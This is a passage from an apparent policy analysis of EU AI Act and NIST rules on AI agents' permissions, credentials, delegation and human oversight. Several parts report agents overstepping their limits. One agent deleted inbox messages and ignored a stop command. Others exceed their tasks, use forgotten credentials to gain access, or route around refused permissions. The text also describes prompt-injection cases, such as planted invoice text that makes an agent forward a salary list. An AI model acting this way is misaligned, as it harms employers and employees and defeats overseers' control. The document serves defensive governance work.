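Article 9 is a better basis for dealing with overreach. It requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must eliminate or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible. These duties apply even when there is no attacker. Agents are known to exceed their tasks, so the provider of a recruitment agent would have to consider that risk. Withholding a permission is a design measure that reduces it. Nannini and colleagues add that the assessment must consider the system's autonomy, including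 which actions it carries out without a person.

But Article 9 does not cover every harm an agent might cause. It covers the harm to employees' privacy when an agent searches personnel files without need, because privacy is a fundamental right. An agent that pays the wrong supplier usually costs the company only money, and Article 9 does not require the provider to guard against that. The provider also chooses the measures, and might monitor the agent closely but leave its permissions broad. Articles 9 and 15 together give the provider of a high-risk agent good reason to limit the agent's permissions, but they do not require least privilege.

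### What a deployer has to do

The provider designs the agent, but the employer's administrator usually creates its accounts and grants its permissions. Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses a high-risk system in accordance with the instructions for use. The Act defines these instructions as the provider's information on, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. Article 26(1) therefore makes a limit on permissions a legal duty only if the provider's instructions include it.

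The following table applies this to an employer that gives the recruitment agent full rights to read, send and delete mail.

| Provider's instruction | Does the employer breach Article 26(1)? |
|---|---|
| Give the agent read access to the applications mailbox and nothing else | Yes |
| Grant only the access that the task requires | Probably, but the parties can dispute what the task requires |
| Tell the agent in its prompt not to send mail | No, if the prompt contains the sentence |
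| Connect the agent to your mail system | No |

An employer that follows the third instruction complies with Article 26(1), even though no technical control enforces the sentence in the prompt. If the agent sends mail anyway, the provider is more likely to be at fault, because it relied on an instruction to the model when Article 15 may have required a technical limit.

Article 13 does not require the instructions to specify permissions, but it does require them to specify the intended purpose, foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, and the level of cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system, with any circumstances that may affect that level. These requirements can lead indirectly to a limit on permissions. If the provider tested the recruitment agent with read-only access, the right to send mail is a circumstance that may well affect its security, and the instructions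 should mention it. Providers also have a commercial reason to be specific, because a clear limit makes the employer responsible for exceeding it, although an agent that can do less may be harder to sell.

Whatever the instructions contain, Article 26(4) requires a deployer to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The Act defines input data to include data that a system acquires directly. For an agent, this would cover the messages and files that it fetches through its tools. An employer that decides which folders the recruitment agent can open therefore at least partly controls the agent's input data. If the agent ranks applicants partly on old complaints from the personnel files of their relatives, the employer has probably breached Article 26(4).

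This is the closest the Act comes to directly requiring deployers to restrict what an agent reads, but the duty concerns data quality. A file becomes input data only when the agent acquires it and bases an output on it, so giving the agent access to irrelevant files it never opens is not in itself a breach. The paragraph also does not restrict sending, deleting or paying. A deployer that wants to rely on it for access control would do best to check that each folder it connects is relevant, although the Act does not require this.

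### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

Providers were meant to learn what "appropriate" cybersecurity involves from a harmonised standard, which CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting as prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May 2026 draft released for comment, supports Article 15(5).

The enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May. In Germany the public could comment until 15 July, according to a notice from DIN, the German standards body, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In June the catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* listed 12 January 2027 as the publication date. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft on risk management for Article 9, also went to enquiry in May.

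The timetable may be short because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for the late AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, they can publish without a formal vote, leaving the comments for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this procedure applies to six of the most delayed drafts. A first edition published this way could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Even after publication, providers would have no presumption of compliance until the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

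Two public indications of how the standard will treat privileges point in somewhat different directions. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from drafts of January 2026, report that prEN 18282 uses the read-only mail agent as an example and flags open-ended code execution as a risk. But the drafts were confidential, and they describe their account of what the standards will require as an inference from the Act.

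Only the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions in the May draft are free to read. The table of contents lists measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, which are the categories in Article 15(5). Clause 10.6, on threats related to generative AI models, is at most two pages long. No heading mentions permissions, tools or agents. The definitions cover prompt injection, including instructions hidden in documents and web content. They also define an "operational vulnerability" as an exploitable weakness in a system's configuration, environment or use, and excessive permissions would fit this description well.

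The draft's scope may matter more than any single clause. CEN and CENELEC limit it to security problems specific to AI and leave conventional cybersecurity to other standards. An agent's permissions involve both. Managing an account's rights on a mail server and protecting its key from theft are conventional security work. But the agent's right to send mail is removed because its model may follow instructions in a stranger's text, and that risk is specific to AI. A provider could follow the standard closely and still have to look elsewhere for rules on credentials.

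Even if a clause recommended read-only access, the draft's principles would let a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided it justifies them in the technical documentation. A provider can nearly always remove an unused permission, so this exception should rarely justify leaving a mail agent able to delete messages. The draft also has a clause on documenting instructions for use. If the final version requires providers to list the permissions for which they tested a system, Article 26(1) would require deployers to follow that list. The principles also allow the draft to be used for systems that are not high-risk, so the software company could apply it voluntarily to the ordinary office agent.

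### Why ISO/IEC 27090 gives no presumption of compliance

ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance document on the cybersecurity of AI systems, covers some of the same topics. According to Nannini and colleagues, it addresses prompt injection and privilege escalation through chains of tools. It reached the final draft stage in March 2026. CEN and CENELEC took some of the definitions in prEN 18282 from an earlier version.

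A provider that follows ISO/IEC 27090 gets no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Article 40 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, and an international standard does not gain it just by covering the same subject. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, gives no presumption either, even though organisations can be certified against its requirements. ISO/IEC 27090 is also guidance, so it contains no testable requirements that an assessor could check a provider against.

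Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may show in other ways that its system meets Article 15. Nannini and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that providers cannot use ISO/IEC 27090 to satisfy the Act's cybersecurity obligations. A threat analysis based on ISO/IEC 27090 could be useful evidence that the provider considered prompt injection and limited the agent's permissions accordingly, although the provider would still have to persuade the authority that those limits were appropriate.

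## What NIST recommends on access control for agents

The AI RMF does not limit an agent's permissions either. NIST's detailed advice on this is in separate cybersecurity work, most of it from 2026 and unfinished. The advice is voluntary for private companies, and following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. But it is far more specific than the Act about how an administrator should set up an agent's accounts and credentials.

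### Outcomes in the AI RMF

Each subcategory of the AI RMF describes an outcome and leaves the organisation to decide how to achieve it. Five of them are relevant to what the office agent can access.

| Subcategory | Outcome | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.4 | Transparent policies, procedures and other controls for managing risk | The employer writes down who may approve a new permission |
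| Govern 1.6 | An inventory of AI systems | The employer knows that the agent exists and who runs it |
| Govern 6.1 | Policies on risks from third parties, including infringement of their rights | The employer vets the software company and the makers of connected tools |
| Map 3.3 | A documented scope for the system's use | The agent handles mail and invoices but not recruitment |
| Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience "evaluated and documented" | The employer tests whether a planted email can make the agent send out the salary list |

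The inventory matters because an administrator cannot restrict an agent she does not know about, and an employee can connect one to a company mailbox by typing a password. Under Govern 1.6, the mechanisms for the inventory "are resourced according to organizational risk priorities", so the employer decides how thorough to be. A useful entry would list the agent's tools and its permissions in each, but an entry with only a name and an owner would also fit the text.

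Govern 6.1 calls for a policy on risks from third parties, which for an office agent include the laboratory that trained the model, the software company, and whoever wrote each tool. A tool from a public repository receives whatever the agent sends it, which could be the text of an invoice or a whole personnel file. The subcategory does not specify what a tool may receive.

An employer achieves Measure 2.7, which concerns evaluation, if it tests the agent, finds that a planted email can make the agent forward the salary list, and documents the result. The employer's response falls under the Manage function and depends on how much risk it will tolerate. An employer could therefore achieve all five outcomes with an agent that can read every file and pay any sum. NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and a fixed limit that suited a bank would make little sense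 for a florist. Without fixed limits, however, an auditor cannot use the framework alone to show that a permission was excessive.

NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, adds suggested actions under many of the subcategories. It recommends that the inventory record the underlying model, its version, how the organisation accesses it and any known problems. It also recommends putting security requirements in third-party contracts and checking vendors before purchase. Under Measure 2.7, it lists autonomous agents among the threats to assess and recommends that organisations test their own systems with prompt injection attacks. The profile also describes attacks through material that the system retrieves, like the fake supplier query. But NIST published it in July 2024, mainly for systems that generate content, and it does not specify what an agent's credentials should allow.

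### The concept paper of February 2026

NIST began working on the missing detail in early 2026. In February, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, took up the question of permissions. On 5 February it published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and invited comments until 2 April.

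In one of the paper's three use cases, an agent much like the office agent manages calendars, works on policy documents and drafts recommendations, with delegated access to several data sources. The other two use cases are agents for security work and for software development. The project would cover agents inside an organisation, where there is more control over the agent and the systems it reaches. For now it excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and answers from them, although such a system can reveal a salary just as easily.

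Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask whether access policies can change while the agent is in use, such as when it gains a new tool. The two questions are related because if policies can change during use, the administrator doesn't have to grant every permission in advance.

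Booth and colleagues also ask how to determine the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it, and whether the user may see the combined response. Suppose an employee may see her department's monthly payroll total and its list of staff, but not individual salaries. The total was 40,000 euros in January and 43,500 in February, and the only change was that one colleague joined. An agent that reads both totals and the staff list can work out that the colleague earns 3,500 euros and tell her. Checking her access to each file does not prevent this, because she may see all of them and none contains the salary.

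Booth and colleagues ask three questions about delegation: how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it can convey the intent behind that action, and how its identity can be tied to a person's. A statement of intent would help the payment system judge a request. But if the model writes the statement, text planted in an email can influence it too, so the payment system would need independent evidence of what the employee wanted. Booth and colleagues also ask how to limit the damage after a prompt injection, which is sensible because filters may not catch every attack.

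The paper names six standards that the project might use.

| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Lets an agent find and call tools in a uniform way | Connect the agent to mail and payments |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 | Issues tokens that carry permissions | Allow the agent to read mail but not send it |
| OpenID Connect | Establishes who a user is, on top of OAuth | Show which employee set the task |
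| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Gives running software a cryptographic identity | Show that a request comes from this agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Close the agent's accounts when the employer retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Expresses detailed access rules based on attributes | Limit payments by supplier and amount |

Most of these standards are older than the current generation of agents. The project's premise is that organisations can secure agents largely by adapting what they already use for people and ordinary software. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. The NCCoE project is still listed there as "planned".

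Comments that NIST received on agents suggest that the premise is only partly right. In March the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, answered a parallel NIST request about agent security. A group of its members said that agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are "still maturing" in their use and deployment. A standard may therefore exist while the employer's mail system supports only "read all mail". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported comments from two industry coalitions about agents that shop for people online. The coalitions said that current bot detection mostly tries to block automation and cannot recognise an agent that a customer has properly authorised. They want a cryptographic link between the agent and that customer.

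### Advice on identity, tokens and scope

NIST's most practical advice so far is in *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo that draws on the public comments. The post is not a formal guideline, but it is clear about which habits to drop.

If an employee gives an office agent her own login, the payment system cannot distinguish her payments from the agent's, and neither can anyone who later needs to know who made a payment. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The same problem arises when an employee runs an agent on her laptop under her own account, since the agent can then open everything she can. For local agents, NIST suggests a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which parts of the machine the agent can access.

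The post also advises against static keys and long-lived tokens, which people often leave unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly, grant few permissions and work only with the intended service. It points to a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) for binding a token to a second secret.

Good tokens do not help much if the permissions behind them are broad. Agents may try several routes to a goal and use unexpected tools or data, which can lead them to delete an entire dataset. NIST adds that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An administrator who restricts the office agent to one mailbox must therefore also ensure that no message in it contains the payroll password. The post also warns against relying heavily on human approval to make up for loose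 permissions.

On 27 October NIST followed its post on habits to avoid with a second in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It covers the design of the systems that issue and manage agents' identities.

On 15 September, between the two posts, NIST (2026) finalised NISTIR 8587, its guidelines on protecting identity tokens, access tokens and assertions from forgery, theft and misuse. An assertion is a signed statement from one system to another about who a user is. An attacker steals a token by copying a valid one, and forges a token by making his own, for instance after stealing the identity service's signing key. Forgery is worse for the employer, because short expiry times do not stop an attacker who can make new tokens at will. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the guidance as a joint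 product of the two agencies. It covers tokens in general, but Booth and colleagues had already listed the draft among the guidelines they would apply to agents.

### One request, step by step

The NCCoE intends to publish a practice guide with example implementations. It has not built them yet, but the August post and the standards in the concept paper together form a recognisable pattern. Suppose an employee types, "Pay the invoices that came in this week," and the mail contains two, for 300 and 1,200 euros. The limits and times below are illustrative.

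1. The employer has registered the agent under its own identifier, with a named owner. When the host software starts, SPIRE checks that it is the expected program and issues it a cryptographic identity.
2. The employee logs in through OpenID Connect. The host asks the employer's authorisation server for a token, which names her as the person who delegated the task and the agent as the party acting for her.
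3. The server issues a token that permits reading the invoice folder and nothing else. Only the mail system accepts it, it expires after ten minutes, and DPoP ties it to a key held by the host.
4. The model outputs a call to search the folder. The mail system checks the token and returns the two invoices.
5. To pay, the host needs different tokens. It requests one for each invoice, using an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry the amount, the recipient's account and the invoice number.
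6. A policy service outside the model compares each payment with the employer's rules and with the employee's own rights. The rules allow the agent to pay up to 500 euros to an account already on file. The service approves the payment of 300 euros and holds the other until the employee confirms it.
7. The payment system carries out the approved payment and records both the agent and the employee who delegated the task.

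A stolen copy of the mail token is now almost useless. If an invoice contains a planted instruction to forward the salary list, the agent cannot carry it out with the tokens it holds, because none of them lets it read the personnel files or send mail. It could request new tokens, but the authorisation server can refuse. If the planted text changes the supplier's bank details, the policy service stops the payment because the new account is not on file.

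The pattern does not catch a false 300-euro invoice that names a real supplier and its real account. It also misses thirty such invoices unless the policy service limits the total.

The second and third steps also depend on something translating "pay the invoices" into a folder and a type of payment. If the model does this, it is choosing its own permissions, and planted text could cause it to request more. The employer can limit those permissions, for example by never issuing this agent a token for the personnel files, but deciding what the task needs within that limit still takes judgement.

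NIST's zero-trust guidance, SP 800-207, calls for granting access session by session and not trusting a request merely because it comes from inside the company network. Surapani and colleagues recommend the stricter approach of checking every tool call. The difference matters for agents because an agent may read a planted instruction halfway through a session that began properly.

### When one agent delegates to another

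Suppose the office agent passes the larger invoice to a second agent, which compares invoices with contracts. The contract is in Polish, so the second agent calls a third, run by an outside translation firm.

OAuth can handle the first step, from the employee to the office agent. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* says the later steps are difficult because information about identity, accountability and permitted scope can fragment as it passes from one agent to the next. WorkOS, which sells login software, similarly advises anyone who depends on long chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

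The employer could let each agent forward the token it received. The translation agent could then read the whole invoice folder, and the mail system's records would show only the office agent. DPoP would block this because the token works only with the office agent's key. Alternatively, each agent could use its own credentials. But then the checking agent's request to the contract archive would not identify the employee behind it, and the archive would release the contract even if she had no right to see it, which is the confused deputy problem again.

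It is better to issue a new, narrower token at each step, and NIST wants authority to shrink as agents pass it on. This is feasible inside one company, though someone still has to decide what the sub-task requires. If that decision is left to the office agent's model, a planted instruction can make it request as much access as the agent's own permissions allow. Narrowing tokens is harder between companies because the translation firm does not use the employer's authorisation server, and the two firms may describe permissions differently.

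Existing standards are also better at recording a chain of agents than at controlling it. Under RFC 8693, OAuth's specification for exchanging tokens, a token can list the earlier agents in a chain, but the system that receives it must not use them to decide whether to grant access. It may consider the original user and the current agent. An archive that follows the specification therefore cannot use the list to refuse a request that passed through an untrusted agent. The August post mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which carries a request's context through a series of calls so that the request's authority can be narrowed along the way.

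The technical community is still working on the problem. It came up repeatedly at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth and many other internet standards. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports discussions in the OAuth group, in a second group on the identity of running software, and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation by agents. She notes that standards bodies have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades, and that agents raise the unresolved problems again at greater speed and scale. She also asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person it acts for. In the example, a token that names the employee at every step would also reveal her identity to the translation firm.

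### Network limits

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by restricting which systems an agent can contact. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting an agent's access to the information, systems and tools its task needs. Where possible, they recommend a strict allowlist, which blocks all network destinations except those listed. Traffic the agent needs should pass through a monitored gateway, and agents should communicate with each other only through intended channels. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but note that the practices may also apply to deployers.

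An office agent's allowlist could contain only the mail system, the payment system and the model's own service. The agent could not then call the translation firm's agent unless an administrator added that address. It could still leak the salary list by email if its permissions allowed it to, because the mail system has to be on the allowlist. Network limits therefore work best together with narrow permissions.

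### Control overlays for agents

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, has long included least privilege as control AC-06. Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their information systems, and many private organisations use it voluntarily. AC-06 restricts access to what assigned tasks require, both for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users". That phrase describes the office agent well, although NIST wrote it with conventional software in mind.

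The catalogue is general, so NIST is preparing control overlays, which select controls for one kind of system and adapt them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists separate planned use cases for a single agent and for several agents that work together. According to ExecutiveGov, the original concept paper's example of an agent was an enterprise copilot that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows. An overlay could set out how AC-06 applies to such an agent and which other controls it needs.

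NIST has not yet published a control overlay for agents. In a draft outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) put the agent volume, NISTIR 8605D, last in a series of five reports. Drafts of the first two were due by the end of June 2026, and the full series is due to be final in 2027 if resources allow. On 20 October, NIST renamed the project to use the term "super intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated that day but still lists the agent overlays as "proposed use cases", and its only overlay text is the January outline.

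That outline concerns predictive AI, such as software that scans CVs and predicts how well candidates will do. Under its sample text for AC-06, an organisation is to identify the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". Including models is useful, because a model's own access also needs limits. But the stated aim is to make the model available only to the right people. An organisation that uses an agent also has to protect its mail, files and money from what the model does, and the agent overlay will need controls for that.

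The outline also assumes that an organisation has already implemented the catalogue's standard controls for systems of moderate impact, which include AC-06. A small company that has not done this would need to implement those controls before the agent overlay. NIST is also developing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In a discussion paper from May, NIST (2026) included access control among the agent issues that the profile will help organisations address.

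An employer that deploys an office agent in December 2026 can apply AC-06 directly and use the August post to decide what that control means for accounts and tokens. The employer still has to decide which files and payments the task requires.

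## Human oversight of agents under both instruments

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but a person may still have to judge what it does within those limits. From December 2027, the AI Act requires this oversight for the recruitment agent but not for the ordinary office agent. The AI RMF covers both agents, but it is voluntary.

### What the provider has to build

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements limits on permissions.

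Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight measures must be proportionate to a high-risk system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An agent that takes fifty steps on its own presumably needs stronger measures than one that pauses after each step, but the article has no scale for matching measures to autonomy.

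Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Article 14(4) | What overseers must be able to do | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The HR officer knows that it reads scanned CVs badly, and sees which ones it has opened |
| (b) | Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on its output | The screen shows the application beside the ranking, with a warning |
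| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 7 means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She puts a rejected candidate back on the shortlist |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops it before it sends the remaining rejections |

The over-reliance in point (b) is called automation bias. The point applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. An agent's request for approval is much like a recommendation, because "Send this rejection?" already suggests an answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong,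 the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers remain aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough to resist it.

There is also no settled test of whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits well enough. A draft harmonised standard, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 has to address the gap in oversight that arises when a system carries out many steps by itself.

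The stop control in point (e) needs to work outside the model, because a "stop" typed into the chat is another instruction that the model may not follow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable control would halt the host software and cancel the agent's tokens.

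Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera images. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. No other part of Article 14 expressly requires human confirmation before an action, so the provider of the recruitment agent can choose other forms of oversight.

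### What the deployer has to do

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 26(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. An employer can therefore assign oversight to one HR officer or to a rota of staff, but not to an intern who has no authority to overrule the hiring manager.

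Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An employer that ran a high-risk agent this way would breach Article 26(2) even if it had named an overseer, because the overseer would lack the necessary authority and support.

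Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. For example, if the HR officer notices that the recruitment agent ranks applicants lower if they have taken parental leave, the employer must stop using the agent without waiting for proof of discrimination. The employer therefore needs another way to process applications in the meantime. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

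The duty to suspend does not clearly cover a risk that arises because the deployer ignored the instructions, for instance by connecting the agent to personnel files. But a deployer that did this would be breaching Article 26(1) and would have to end that use anyway.

### Oversight in the AI RMF

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) deals with oversight mainly in three subcategories. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define and differentiate people's roles in overseeing AI systems and in working with them. For the office agent, the employer might assign an accounts clerk to approve payments and an administrator to monitor the agent's activity.

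Map 3.5 calls for the organisation to define, assess and document its oversight processes. The employer could assess the clerk's approvals by mixing a false invoice in with the real ones. In the text reproduced by myctrl.tools, NIST's Playbook, a companion set of suggestions, describes evaluating the effectiveness of oversight before deployment as vitally important in high-stakes settings.

Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and for the people responsible to know that this is their job. The Playbook suggests regularly reviewing the thresholds for shutting a system down, planning backup systems and preserving material for later investigation. Organisations may adopt as many or as few of these suggestions as they like.

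| Point | AI Act (high-risk systems) | AI RMF (voluntary, any system) |
|---|---|---|
| Means of stopping the system | Article 14(4)(e) | Manage 2.4 |
| Safe failure | Article 14(4)(e) | Measure 2.6 |
| Competent, trained overseers | Article 26(2) | Govern 2, Map 3.4 |
| Awareness of automation bias | Article 14(4)(b) | No counterpart in the core |
| Confirmation by two people | Article 14(5), for biometric identification | No counterpart |
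| Notifying an authority of a risk | Article 26(5) | No counterpart |
| Policy on how people and AI divide the work | No counterpart for deployers | Govern 3.2 |
| Assessment of the organisation's own oversight process | No express duty for deployers | Map 3.5 |

The two instruments also have different grounds for taking a system out of use. Article 26(5) applies when a system poses a risk to people, even if it is working as its provider intended, while Manage 2.4 applies when a system departs from its intended use, whether or not anyone is in danger. An office agent that keeps paying the same invoice twice would fall under Manage 2.4. It would not trigger Article 26(5), even if it were high-risk, because the only loss is the company's money.

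### Approval, supervision and review

Apart from the two-person rule, neither instrument specifies when a person should step in. A person can approve a tool call before the host lets it proceed, supervise the agent as it works and interrupt it if necessary, or review completed actions and correct what they can. How much each form of oversight achieves depends on the action. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to intervene during a task and contest the result afterwards.

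When the office agent reads mail, technical limits on its permissions provide most of the protection. Prior approval is of little use, because a single request about invoices may involve opening forty messages, and the employee cannot judge a message that nobody has read yet. If she supervises the agent as it works, she might notice it searching the wrong folder, but by then it has read some of the contents. A later review of the logs could show that the agent opened forty messages to find two invoices, which is a good reason to narrow its access.

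Approval works better when the agent sends mail, because the draft shows the recipient, the text and the attachments. A supervisor can stop a series of messages, but a single message is sent too quickly to stop. After a review, the employer can send a correction or an apology, but it cannot retrieve a salary list from a stranger's inbox. The employer could reasonably require approval only for messages that have an attachment or go outside the company.

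Before approving an agent's payment, a clerk needs to see the invoice and the supplier's account on file. If the approval request shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the clerk cannot see whether the account number has changed, which is what a fraudster would alter. A supervisor who notices one strange payment can stop the rest of the batch. A review at the end of the day may find an invoice that the agent paid twice. Regular suppliers will usually return the extra money, but a fraudster will not return a payment found in the same review.

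Supervision and review help only while an action can still be stopped or reversed. For an irreversible action, prior approval is a person's last chance to prevent harm. Whether such an action needs approval depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. Nearly all emails are irreversible, for example, but most are harmless. An employer may let the agent pay 300 euros to a known supplier without asking, because the payment limit caps the loss. If the agent could pay 80,000 euros to a new account, a single error could cost the whole sum. An employer that cannot accept that risk needs someone to approve the payment first.

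Even then, approval prevents only the errors that the approver notices. If wrong payments would cost 200,000 euros a year without approval, and the clerk catches 60% of them by value, the employer still loses 80,000 euros a year. If that is too much, the employer should lower the payment limit or withdraw the permission.

### How carefully people approve

A common objection to prior approval is that it becomes routine when there are many requests. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on this.

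Yan ran an experiment in August with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as answering mail and booking travel. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned tasks. One group decided on every action. Another decided only on ten actions that an AI model had flagged, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The remaining participants set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting.

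Participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. Those who saw only flagged actions blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked about 40%. The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the actions the system asked about. The table shows how often participants approved each of the seven actions when asked.

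| Action beyond the task | Every action reviewed | Only flagged actions reviewed | Own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
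| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some participants may have wanted the extra help, especially the call to the airport, in which case their approval was a genuine decision. The experiment was also short and involved no real money, so it is weak evidence about fatigue over months. Yan assigned some later participants to the standing-rules group without randomising, which makes that group's result less certain. Still, people who saw eight fewer requests did not block more of the overreach, so reducing the number of requests does not by itself make people more careful.

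Developers have more experience with agents but report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

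Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports from a non-representative sample and does not show that awareness causes carelessness. But it suggests that warnings about over-reliance, which Article 14(4)(b) encourages, will not be enough.

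In the survey, 57% of developers watched the agent's output as it worked and intervened when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than others did. This approach may suit code, which a developer can usually restore from an earlier version, but it is a poor model for payments.

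People may frequently approve an agent's requests without trusting the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on reviewing them because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. Agents are also designed to look for another route when someone refuses a permission, according to the same study. If the clerk refuses a payment, the employer therefore has to make sure that the agent cannot split it into smaller ones.

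Careless approval of an agent's actions can cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect of a command clear (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often approval fails.

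Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, accept that people cannot review every request from a large number of agents. They add that the harm may occur before the request, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. For example, the agent may already have copied figures from personnel files into a draft email by the time a reviewer sees it. They still consider approval valuable if a policy outside the agent checks the earlier steps, asks a person for approval only in selected cases and shows that person the relevant context.

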